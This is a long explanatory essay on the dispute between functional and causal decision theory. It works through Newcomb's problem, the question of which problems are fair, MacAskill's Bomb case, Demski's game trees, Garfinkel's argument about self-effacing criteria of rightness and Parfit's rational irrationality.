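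Even the engineer might not choose FDT. If someone in the agent's environment is set to punish FDT, the engineer would be wise to build something different. She can also change what the agent cares about. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the police have arrested a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she has nothing to lose by staying silent. If the clone stays silent too, they serve two years between them instead of ten, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT therefore allows the clones to cooperate. Similarly, a man too proud to give in will refuse blackmail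 under CDT, and a blackmailer who can predict his refusal will leave him alone.

For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares think problems with the same structure are common, because making credible agreements and resisting threats both involve other people's predictions of what an agent will do. If they are right, an engineer has more reason to care how her agent handles predictors. And Schwarz's remedy changes the agent's preferences, so it doesn't help an agent that is selfish. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT.

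In January 2019, replying to a reader, Schwarz proposed measuring how well each theory does across many kinds of decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By this measure a blackmail demand counts equally for both theories, however rarely an FDT agent receives one, and selfish CDT agents generally do better. He added that he could not prove his measure was the better one. It scores theories on the chooser's question, so it will appeal only to people who already think the history of a situation is irrelevant to what one should do in it. A defender of FDT who averages over a whole population has the same problem, since that average will appeal only to people who think the history matters.

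### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT wins to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. They grant that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that no theory is safe from arrangements like these. To show what they are excluding, they invent a rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. It does poorly in most situations but very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. That predictor is unfair because she responds to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do.

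One of Schwarz's readers defended FDT in the same way. If an environment punishes agents for the theory they start with, the reader wrote, the problem is "unsolvable by any decision theory" and so can hardly count against FDT. This reply shows that the stake example isn't evidence that FDT is a worse theory than CDT. But MacAskill uses the example to show that the best procedure varies from world to world. The reply doesn't answer that point, because a person living among the burners needs a procedure that keeps her alive whether or not they treat her fairly.

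Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes whoever acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. The punisher responds only to what people do, so the problem seems to pass the informal test, yet it looks unfair to the FDT agent. Intuitively, one should compare her results with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to translate problems from one kind of agent to another in general.

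Schwarz's Procreation case has much the same structure. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would quite possibly have had none, and the man would not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. He will then have a much worse life than a CDT agent in the same position, who can ignore his father's choice and stay childless.

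In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, part of a long exchange between bloggers, Heighn argues that Procreation is unfair to FDT. The objection has some merit, because in Schwarz's story the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows, so only an FDT son shares his father's reasoning. If each son's father followed the same theory as the son, FDT sons would mostly exist and be miserable, and CDT sons would mostly not exist, which is worse by the son's own preferences.

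The complaint of unfairness does not answer another of Schwarz's points. An engineer designing the son need only consider the effects of the son's own dispositions, and nothing about the son will change what his father did. She would build a son who stays childless. Under FDT, the son must suppose that FDT *in general* recommends having children, and count everything that would follow, including his own existence. So FDT's recommendation can differ from the engineer's, at least if she judges her designs by their effects. This is awkward for MacAskill's reading as well as for FDT, because a person who wanted to install the most beneficial procedure would not always choose FDT.

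The word "depends" in the informal definition is also unclear. Schwarz asked in his referee report what sort of dependence was meant. If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents achieve more in many fair problems, though not in all, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

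MacAskill makes a similar objection. He thinks the claim that FDT does best in a certain class of problems is a weak argument when nobody has defined that class or shown it to be interesting, and that saying FDT wins in the classic cases begs the question. Two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem by CDT's formula, and the dispute is over which formula is right. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse their opponents of begging the question too. A critic who explains away FDT's winnings by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality is assuming that one-boxing is irrational. Both accusations seem correct to the extent that each side treats Newcomb's problem as independent evidence for its own theory.

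Demski's comments on the *Critique* offer a way to make "fair" precise. He concedes that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" here and could have used the single-player extensive-form game, a standard setting from game theory. This is a decision tree in which some branchings are the agent's choices and others are chance events, with a payoff at the end of every path. If the agent can't tell two points in the tree apart, she must plan to do the same thing at both.

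One can draw Newcomb's problem this way by putting the agent's choice in the tree twice, once for the predictor's simulation of her and once for the agent herself, and stipulating that she can't tell which of the two she is at. A chance event between them makes the forecast wrong one time in a hundred. The plans then get the same scores as under FDT's formula, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The tree specifies choices, chances and payoffs, but it can't specify which theory led the agent to her choice, so nobody can draw a tree in which people burn FDT's followers for following FDT. Demski concludes that this setting cannot represent unfair problems and so needs no separate definition of fairness.

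The trees also help with the punisher who keeps a copy of an FDT agent. For the FDT agent, the copy works like a simulation, so her tree has to include it as a second appearance of her own choice. Other agents face a different tree, in which the copy is just part of the environment. Every plan in the FDT agent's tree loses, so she does as well as anyone facing that tree could.

In a tree of this kind, one can rank complete plans by their expected utility from the starting point, and Demski takes the claim that FDT does better to mean that FDT picks the acts that belong to the best plan. That claim is precise, and where FDT does pick those acts, no other plan has higher expected utility from the start. But the causal decision theorist can answer that game theorists often also require a plan to be best from each later point onward. Demski says that CDT's recommendations amount to that requirement,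 which his own approach drops. The tree settles which problems are fair, but not whether an agent partway along a branch should evaluate her act from where she is or from the start. It also doesn't cover problems with several players, or uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and Demski says the FDT paper concentrated on examples in which such logical uncertainty matters.

### The charge restated in 2026

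*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, revived the dispute. Bentham's Bulldog recommends MacAskill and Schwarz and follows them in much of the essay, but defines the subject more narrowly. On this view, decision theories are about which decisions are rational, while the questions of which dispositions are desirable and how to program an AI are interesting but belong to some other subject. MacAskill was less restrictive, since he thought CDT could be used to assess both acts and agents.

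Bentham's Bulldog also puts the burden of proof on FDT's defenders. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails people for $100, but only people who will pay. Critics of FDT agree that it is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but they think the rational act is to pay once the demand has come. The argument from success therefore starts from a premise they already accept, and it reaches FDT's conclusion only if the beneficial dispositions are also the rational ones. Defenders of FDT believe they are, but Bentham's Bulldog says they need an argument for it. This is a better version of the charge than MacAskill's because it doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky and Soares meant to evaluate. Even if they always meant acts, the success of a kind of agent doesn't by itself show that her acts are rational.

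The essay's other objections to the argument from success are less convincing. One is that FDT can't get anyone the most utility because it has no verdicts until someone explains how other algorithms would differ if one's own, impossibly, had a different output, and nobody has. But then FDT doesn't require anyone to burn to death in MacAskill's Bomb case either, though the essay elsewhere objects that it does. The two objections work only as alternatives, so that FDT either has no verdicts or has wrong ones once someone supplies the missing explanation. Bentham's Bulldog seems to intend this, and writes of the judgments that FDT "supposedly" gives.

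Another objection is that FDT doesn't always bring the most utility. Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophers will think you silly for adopting FDT, which will make you sad. A government could torture everyone who believes it. A predictor could put a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The first two examples concern what people profess to believe, and someone could avoid both by following FDT quietly. Yudkowsky and Soares had already described something like the third and called it unfair, since it rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties the money to the agent's judgment about a decision problem. The cases differ in that Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent is now making. But in both, the money is in place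 before she acts, so a causal decision theorist will see no reason to treat them differently.

According to the essay, followers of EDT also end up better off than anyone else in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. Like MacAskill's hope for his daughter, this claim assumes that the lesion makes people less likely to follow EDT.

Bentham's Bulldog first counted Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, then corrected the number to zero after learning that he doesn't. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) is a reply by someone who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, which would raise the number to one. It proposes a version of FDT that avoids reasoning about impossible worlds. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that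 match her own way of deciding, such as a simulation or a copy of her, using the ordinary methods by which people judge whether two programs compute the same function. For each candidate, she considers what she would gain if her choice also fixed that process's output, and she weights the gain by the probability that the match is real. If nothing she finds improves on CDT's recommendation, she follows CDT.

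Such an agent takes one box when the predictor simulates her. She takes both boxes when the predictor only checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, because she cannot confirm that her choice and the gene match. So at least one theory in FDT's spirit gives verdicts, though the author accepts that they vary with how good the agent is at finding matches.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes the disagreement much as the critics do. It treats a predictor who acts on what an agent would do as, in effect, another player in a game. Players often accept a loss in one branch for gains in others, as when someone turns down a lopsided offer and gets nothing because a reputation for doing so brings better offers. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy," the paper says, and its author doubts that the word "rational" settles who is correct. This explains why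 FDT's verdicts look so bad to critics, but it does not supply the argument that Bentham's Bulldog asked for, since a critic can agree that the policy was worth having and still say that the act is irrational.

Other defenders reject the critics' account of what decision theory is about. When Heighn's opponent wrote that decision theories are not about what kind of agent you want to be, Heighn answered, "Yes they are." *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, by contrast, supposes for the sake of argument that MacAskill was right about FDT playing a different game, and renames the game "commitment theory," the study of what it would have been good to commit oneself to in advance. A commitment theorist can refuse to pay a blackmailer without claiming that refusing is rational, but then no longer disagrees with CDT about which acts are rational. One reader of the essay thought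 this conceded too much, and held that winning the argument over what "rational" means matters more than making FDT's recommendations palatable.

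## Acts that are certain to make things worse: the Bomb case

A defender of FDT can agree that procedures and acts differ and still hold that an act is right whenever the best procedure outputs it. To refute this view, critics need a case in which the best procedure outputs an act that almost everyone would call a mistake. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a weak example, because the agent who leaves the thousand dollars behind still gets a million. Schwarz's blackmail victim, who accepts ruin rather than pay $1, is a better one. But pride or the hope of discouraging the next blackmailer can make refusal look sensible, even to a reader who has agreed to set such reasons aside. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* avoids this problem with the Bomb case, in which there is no blackmailer, the agent will never face such a choice again, and nobody else is alive.

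### The principle and the case

MacAskill starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each of her options would bring should choose the option that brings the most. He thinks nobody needs any form of expected utility theory to work this out, and that every plausible decision theory should respect the principle.

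In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and put nothing there if she forecast Left. Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had forecast Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

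Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take Left, because if her decision function output Left, the simulation would have done so too, the box would have been empty, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill considers this much more implausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT and EDT. He concludes that FDT in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

He anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that she is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle could be written for people who are nearly certain. She needs very little certainty to justify paying the $100 under CDT. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion, CDT's formula implies that she should pay as long as she thinks there is more than one chance in ten million that the bomb is real.

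Some readers think the example relies too much on the horror of burning to death. One commenter on the *Critique* imagined a button that pays $100 and carries a one in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of burning to death. Most people would not press it, although they take far greater risks for less, so the commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* likewise objects to thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other. With the fine, the agent who takes Left loses $1,000 to avoid losing $100, which is less shocking but still violates the principle. The button is also a poor guide to Bomb, because pressing it carries only a tiny risk, while an agent who has seen the bomb and takes Left is certain to burn.

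### The odds before and after

If the predictor examines 10<sup>24</sup> people who would take Left even on seeing a bomb there, she misjudges about one of them, who burns to death. The others find Left empty and take it for free. If she instead examines 10<sup>24</sup> people who would take Right on seeing a bomb, practically all of them find one, and together they pay about 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. If *L* is the loss from burning, in dollars, the costs for one person are as follows.

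| | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take Left | 10<sup>−24</sup> × *L* | *L* |
| Disposed to take Right | About $100 | $100 |

Beforehand, the disposition to take Left is better if

$$10^{-24} \times L < 100, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad L < 10^{26}.$$

The world economy would need about a trillion years at its present size to produce 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. If burning is as bad as losing $1 billion, the disposition to take Left has an expected cost of a millionth of a billionth of a dollar. Causal decision theorists accept this, and an agent who follows CDT would commit to taking Left if she could do so before the prediction. They disagree with FDT's defenders about the right-hand column, where Left is worse.

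FDT's verdict also depends on her trusting the predictor. Another commenter on the *Critique* pointed out that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have met a one in 10<sup>24</sup> failure. Suppose that, before seeing anything, she thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. The disposition to take Left would then carry a one in 2,000 chance of burning. If burning counts as a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $500,000, so FDT would recommend paying the $100. A real person who followed FDT would therefore almost certainly take Right. But MacAskill's story rules out this doubt, and a defender of FDT still has to say what the agent should do if the story is true.

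### A bet that has already lost

Demski replies that one should judge Left by the probabilities that define the problem. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so things could have gone otherwise, and he thinks a decision theorist may insist on counting those other outcomes. He favors the prior-optimal policy, which is the plan covering every possible observation that has the highest expected utility before the agent observes anything. In Bomb, that plan includes taking Left on seeing the bomb. Demski compares an agent who complains about the plan at that point to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and says the bet doesn't look so rational now.

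According to Demski, a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and agents should be scored on how they handle that whole setup. If the problem consisted only of a bomb, an empty box and a fee, FDT would recommend paying the fee. CDT and EDT treat that problem and Bomb as the same, but FDT treats them as radically different. Demski can accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs restricted to problems in which nothing was uncertain from the start, but Bomb is not one of those. Making the predictor infallible would not help the critic, because an agent who would take Left could then never see the bomb.

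Bomb differs from a lost bet because the agent hasn't taken Left yet and can still pay the $100. When the gambler complains, his money is gone, and one can only ask whether he was sensible to bet. Vaniver, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, makes a similar comparison in a comment on the *Critique*, likening critics of FDT to people who call the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. But the passengers didn't know when they boarded that the plane would crash, whereas the agent in Bomb knows before she chooses that there is a bomb in Left.

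In terms of Demski's game trees, taking Left belongs to the plan that is best from the start, but paying is best once the agent sees the bomb. The lost bet illustrates why someone who plans in ignorance should go by the odds. It gives no reason to keep using those odds after learning the outcome, while there is still a choice to make. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) says outright that Left is the right decision, but its reason is that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, which is again a fact about the disposition.

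MacAskill had heard of Demski's standard from a comment on a draft, and he replied with an example about sandwiches. In it, he expects to prefer avocado to hummus, but then tastes both and finds that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the highest expected utility by his prior beliefs, yet he should obviously choose hummus, so judging by the prior is absurd if it means ignoring what one has learned.

Demski answers that a policy chosen by one's prior can still respond to what one learns. Suppose MacAskill is 70 percent sure that he will prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, and that his preferred sandwich is worth $10 to him and the other $6. Before he tastes anything, the policy of always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6, or $8.80. The policy of choosing whichever sandwich he turns out to like more is worth $10. The second policy is therefore better by his prior, and under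 it he chooses hummus if he discovers that he prefers it.

This answers the objection and shows how Demski's standard differs from ordinary planning. MacAskill's plan for what to do if he likes hummus matters only if he does like it, so he ends up with the same lunch whether he plans ahead or waits to find out. In Bomb, the predictor has taken into account what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so her plan for that situation matters even if she never sees one. A plan for one situation can therefore be worth having purely for its effects on what happens in other situations.

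The answer about sandwiches doesn't address MacAskill's second complaint, that expected utility by the prior isn't a compelling standard for comparing decision theories. Demski mainly wants readers to see that FDT's choice is optimal by one coherent standard, even if they reject that standard. There is such a standard, and MacAskill was wrong if he thought that no precise measure of utility favors FDT in Bomb. But the standard favors a plan that includes the act, and a critic can agree that the plan is optimal by that standard and still ask why the agent should carry it out.

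### Paying after losing

The extreme odds in Bomb make it easy to suspect a trick, and Vaniver offers a case without them. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which he stakes two dollars and she stakes one. If she calls the toss correctly, she can demand her winnings or not. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay or refuse. The predictor will honor her demand only if he has predicted that she would pay if she lost. The bet has no other consequences for her. She calls heads, the coin lands tails, and she must choose whether to pay.

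By Guaranteed Payoffs, a bettor who has lost should back out, because paying costs her a dollar and backing out costs nothing. But someone who would back out can't collect when she wins either, so these bets are worth nothing to her. To someone who pays when she loses, each bet is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents per dollar staked. Vaniver objects that the principle stops an agent from cooperating with herself across different ways the world might have gone.

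Another commenter on the *Critique* gave a more everyday example. An innocent person under questioning does better to say that she is innocent than to refuse to answer. But if she refuses only when she is guilty, refusing reveals her guilt. So someone who won't lie, and who doesn't want her response to reveal whether she is guilty, will refuse to answer either way. When she is innocent, she accepts a sure loss because the same policy would have protected her had she been guilty.

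These examples show that Guaranteed Payoffs can leave people who follow it worse off, and not only in one case out of 10<sup>24</sup>. They don't show that the loser of the coin toss has a reason to hand over her dollar, unless the value of the policy gives her one. Vaniver concedes that the step from considering only an act's effects to considering everything "does need justification," and that the case for it has been less compelling than it should be.

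In another comment, Stuart Armstrong rejects Guaranteed Payoffs because of Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker is safe in the city, she has no uncertainty left, so under the principle she should keep her $1,000, as CDT and EDT agents would. Others added that someone who follows the principle could not make credible promises, or deter a nuclear attack by being ready to retaliate. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (July 2026) argues that such situations are common because people constantly leak information about the rules they live by. For example, an employer may hire someone only if she expects him not to slack off.

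One reader of that essay objected that even FDT would not have the hitchhiker pay a human driver, because the driver watches her face and doesn't run her algorithm, and an FDT agent disregards mere correlations. The objection is fair, but it has a plausible answer. To promise honestly, she has to work out what she will do in the city, and her face shows the driver what she concluded. His judgment then depends indirectly on her decision function.

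A critic of FDT can also accept that the hitchhiker's payment violates the principle and conclude that paying is irrational. MacAskill holds roughly that the right sort of person to be is one who pays, but that the act itself is still irrational. He must then reject a common intuition about the hitchhiker while relying on a common intuition about Bomb. If intuitions about cases count as evidence, the hitchhiker case is some evidence against Guaranteed Payoffs, just as Bomb is some evidence against FDT.

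But someone could give up Guaranteed Payoffs because of the hitchhiker and still refuse to take Left. She might hold that keeping to a plan is rational only if it leaves her better off than if she had never had the plan.

| | She keeps to the plan | She breaks it now | She never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Alive | Almost certainly dead |
| Coin bet, after losing | $1 poorer | No change | No change |
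| Bomb, after seeing it | Burns to death | $100 poorer | $100 poorer |

On this view, the hitchhiker should pay, because being someone who pays saved her life. The loser of the coin toss should back out, and the agent in Bomb should take Right, because their plans did them no good as things turned out. The hitchhiker case can therefore at most refute MacAskill's principle. To defend Left, a defender of FDT needs the stronger claim that people should also accept losses for the sake of benefits they would have had if things had gone differently, and the coin bet is the relevant case for that claim.

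A case from Bentham's Bulldog raises a problem for the intermediate view. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9 percent accurate wakes a person only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Waking up is very good for her. Thirty years have now passed since she woke. FDT and the intermediate view both imply that she should cut off her leg, because without the disposition to do so she would probably still be asleep. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since nothing she does now can make it more likely that she woke up.

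This case is harder for FDT than Bomb in one respect. When an FDT agent wakes up, the predictor has judged her correctly, so nobody can excuse her choice as the unlucky outcome of a good bet. It also has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, since she gives something up for a benefit she already has. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg must be responding to some other difference, perhaps that the driver deserves the money and nobody gains from her losing the leg.

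### What the simulation sees

The predictor in Bomb ran a simulation of the agent, but MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. Wei Dai, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among those who explored similar ideas before FDT, points out this important omission in a comment on the *Critique* and works through both possibilities.

Suppose the simulated agent saw that Left was empty. The best plan is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb. The simulated agent takes Left, the predictor therefore predicts Left, and the real agent nearly always finds no bomb. The predictor errs once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, and the agent then pays $100 to take Right, so the plan's expected cost is 10<sup>−22</sup> dollars. Under FDT, as under CDT, an agent who sees the bomb should therefore take Right, so the objection no longer applies.

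The critic needs a predictor who forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells the story this way. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that if the predictor had to write the note before running the simulation, the note could carry no information about where she later put the bomb. In a consistent version, she models an agent who has read the note. She leaves both the note and the bomb if that agent would take Right, and neither if that agent would take Left.

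But then the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one sees, so someone looking at the bomb can't be sure which she is. Armstrong concludes that she should take Left, because given the numbers in the story, she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is, her choice would *cause* the predictor to leave the bomb out and save the real person $100. Unlike the replies about bets and promises, this one defends the act by its own consequences, so a causal decision theorist could accept it.

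Armstrong's argument works only for an agent who is going to take Left. The simulated version of her always sees the bomb, and the real version sees it once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, so when she sees the bomb she is very probably the simulation. If she is going to take Right, both versions see the bomb nearly every time, and she should think it about equally likely that she is either. An even chance of saving someone $100 doesn't justify an even chance of burning to death. So an agent has reason to take whichever box she expects to take.

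The argument also assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real one. Dai considers a person who is selfish and cares only about whichever of the two she turns out to be. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. Dai discusses updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and presumes that his points carry over to FDT. Updateless decision theory ranks complete histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me," so it can't represent this kind of selfishness and in effect makes agents care about their copies. Dai thinks that humans plausibly have such selfish values, and that this version of the Bomb argument therefore works against applying the theory to them. He sees less of a problem for AI systems, since it makes little sense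 to build one with those values.

Bentham's Bulldog gives the same argument from self-interest, and adds that the agent can know she is not the simulation, because she is conscious and one can stipulate that the simulation isn't. This stipulation is doubtful, since perhaps any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious. A critic can avoid the issue by supposing that the predictor makes her forecast without simulating the agent. Armstrong says that the agent should then take Right if she knows that the forecast was Right. FDT still recommends Left, provided that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. The simulation reply therefore can't support FDT's verdict in general. Where it does apply, the agent isn't certain that she will burn, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't cover her case.

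One commenter replied to Dai that even the selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. On this view, her only problem is that she failed to make a beneficial commitment. Dai agreed that she would want to, but imagined her answering that she had made no commitment and that, given her selfish values, taking Right was rational. He wrote that he was "not sure how to reply to that," except by showing that something is wrong with her values.

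## From a good procedure to a right act: the missing premise

Dai's selfish agent admits that she would have liked to bind herself to take Left, but insists that Right is rational now that she hasn't. To show that she is wrong, a defender of FDT needs a premise connecting the value of a procedure to the rationality of the acts it outputs. An unusually clear attempt to state that premise appears in a long exchange in the comments on *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (Shlegeris 2019), an "ask me anything" post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), defended FDT. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, leaned toward CDT, though he called his view tentative.

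### Garfinkel's five steps

Bensinger's main objection to CDT was that it tends to get people less utility. He thought that anyone who values anything in life more than the "ritual" by which she makes decisions should prefer FDT. He didn't think this begged the question, because causal decision theorists want utility too. Garfinkel replied that it was still unclear how this counted against R_CDT, the claim about which acts are rational. He thought the full argument would have to go something like this:

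1. Agents who implement P_CDT can expect less utility over their lives than agents who implement some other procedure.
2. Agents should implement whatever procedure will earn them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
3. Therefore, agents should not implement P_CDT.
4. The correct criterion of rightness is not self-effacing. That is, if agents should not implement P_X, then R_X is false.
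5. Therefore, R_CDT is false.

Garfinkel calls the fourth step "No Self-Effacement." Without it, the argument supports a conclusion only about decision procedures. Under R_CDT, an agent who will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is right to make herself a one-boxer before the prediction, but she still acts wrongly when she later leaves the thousand dollars behind. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the first three steps without changing her view of which acts are right.

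Garfinkel notes that the second step doesn't specify whether to measure expected utility causally or evidentially. He doubts that this matters much, but it does affect who will accept the third step. If one counts only what adopting a procedure would cause, causal decision theorists will agree that an agent should drop P_CDT while she can still influence the forecast. If one also counts what adopting it would merely indicate, they will reject the second step, and the argument fails before it reaches No Self-Effacement.

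Bensinger suggested comparing actual average utility instead, since the theories disagree about what expected utility is. Garfinkel answered that a person who takes bad gambles and gets lucky hasn't decided more rationally than a person who takes good ones and loses. Averaging over many people would remove the luck, but one would still have to choose whether to average over new predictions or over boxes whose contents are already fixed.

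### The conflict with Don't Make Things Worse

Garfinkel rejects No Self-Effacement because it conflicts with "Don't Make Things Worse", a principle he finds much more plausible. Under this principle, it is not rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. R_CDT satisfies the principle, but R_FDT does not. The principle is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs.

According to Garfinkel, no criterion can satisfy both principles. But the conflict depends on a further premise, which is easy to overlook because both sides readily accept it. The derivation also uses another of Garfinkel's wordings of No Self-Effacement, under which, if it is rational to commit to a procedure, every act the procedure produces is rational.

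- Before the forecast, it is rational for the agent to adopt a procedure that leaves the thousand behind when she sees both boxes full. (This is the further premise.)
- If it is rational to adopt a procedure, then the acts it outputs are rational. (No Self-Effacement)
- So when she sees both boxes full, it is rational to leave the thousand behind.
- But leaving it behind definitely makes things worse, by $1,000, so it is not rational. (Don't Make Things Worse)

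Someone could keep both principles by denying the further premise, but they would have to say that it is irrational to make oneself a one-boxer even when doing so would raise one's chance of a million dollars from 1 percent to 99 percent. That is hard to believe, and it is even harder to defend if the predictor is infallible. The agent then knows that she will get $1,000,000 if she adopts the one-boxing procedure and $1,000 if she doesn't. Declining would definitely make things worse, so by Don't Make Things Worse it is irrational to decline. As long as she has at least one rational option, it must be rational to adopt the procedure, and the contradiction follows.

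To explain which principle he would give up, Garfinkel describes a variant of MacAskill's Bomb case. A predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he predicts that the agent will open it, and a bomb if he predicts that she won't. The predictor is wrong about one time in a trillion. For the story to work, he has to consider what she would do if she saw a bomb. She enters the room and sees a bomb. If she opens the box, she will die horribly. If she walks away, she will return to her family and live a full and healthy life, and she badly wants to live. Garfinkel thinks it would be deeply irrational for her to open the box.

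Garfinkel then considers the agent's choice before the prediction is made. She knows that she would walk away from a bomb, so she will almost certainly find one. She can take a pill that will turn her into someone who would open the box anyway. The pill would make her nearly certain to get the million, with one chance in a trillion of blowing herself up. In expected utility terms, it is worth taking unless dying is as bad for her as losing about 10<sup>18</sup> dollars. Garfinkel finds it fairly intuitive that taking the pill is rational, and sees nothing very odd in rationally committing oneself to violate principles of rationality later.

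He presents this as a description of his own intuitions. The example is still useful, because defenders of FDT agree with him about the pill. They disagree with him only about whether the value of taking the pill carries over to the act of opening the box.

Another participant in the exchange thought the example didn't explain why opening the box is bad from the agent's present point of view when her earlier self wanted her to be someone who would open it. The commenter's explanation was that seeing the bomb had in effect changed what she cares about. She used to care about the worlds where she finds a million dollars as well as those where she finds a bomb, and now she cares only about the worlds with the bomb. Causal decision theorists explain this more simply by saying that her aims are the same but she can no longer influence the prediction. Both explanations are consistent, and neither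 settles whether she should open the box.

### Parfit on rational irrationality

Garfinkel recalled Derek Parfit's argument, in the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that a theory of rationality can be self-effacing and still be correct. Parfit discusses the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. He calls a person "never self-denying" if she never does what she believes will be worse for her. Such a person is related to the Self-interest Theory roughly as someone who runs P_CDT is related to R_CDT.

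Parfit's terms differ slightly from Garfinkel's. He calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should come to believe some other theory. He calls it indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve its aims would make her achieve them less well. Garfinkel's complaint about P_CDT is closer to indirect self-defeat. Parfit thinks neither property shows that a theory is false.

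One of his examples is an early version of the hitchhiker case, in which a man's car has broken down in the desert. The man is never self-denying, so he knows that he would not pay for a ride once he was home, and because he can't lie convincingly, the driver who could take him home knows it too. He can't solve this by deciding to keep his word, because he can't decide to do something he knows he will not do, so he spends the night in the desert.

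Defenders of FDT use the hitchhiker as evidence against CDT, but Parfit concludes that his stranded driver is no evidence against the Self-interest Theory. The man is stranded because of his disposition, and the theory implies that he should change it and become trustworthy if he can, since that would be better for him. Bensinger's remark about ritual is much weaker for the same reason. On the Self-interest Theory, the aim is for one's life to go well, and being rational is not a separate aim. A person who would live better by deciding in some other way therefore has every reason to do so.

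Parfit's most vivid example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats are useless against someone in this state, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational.

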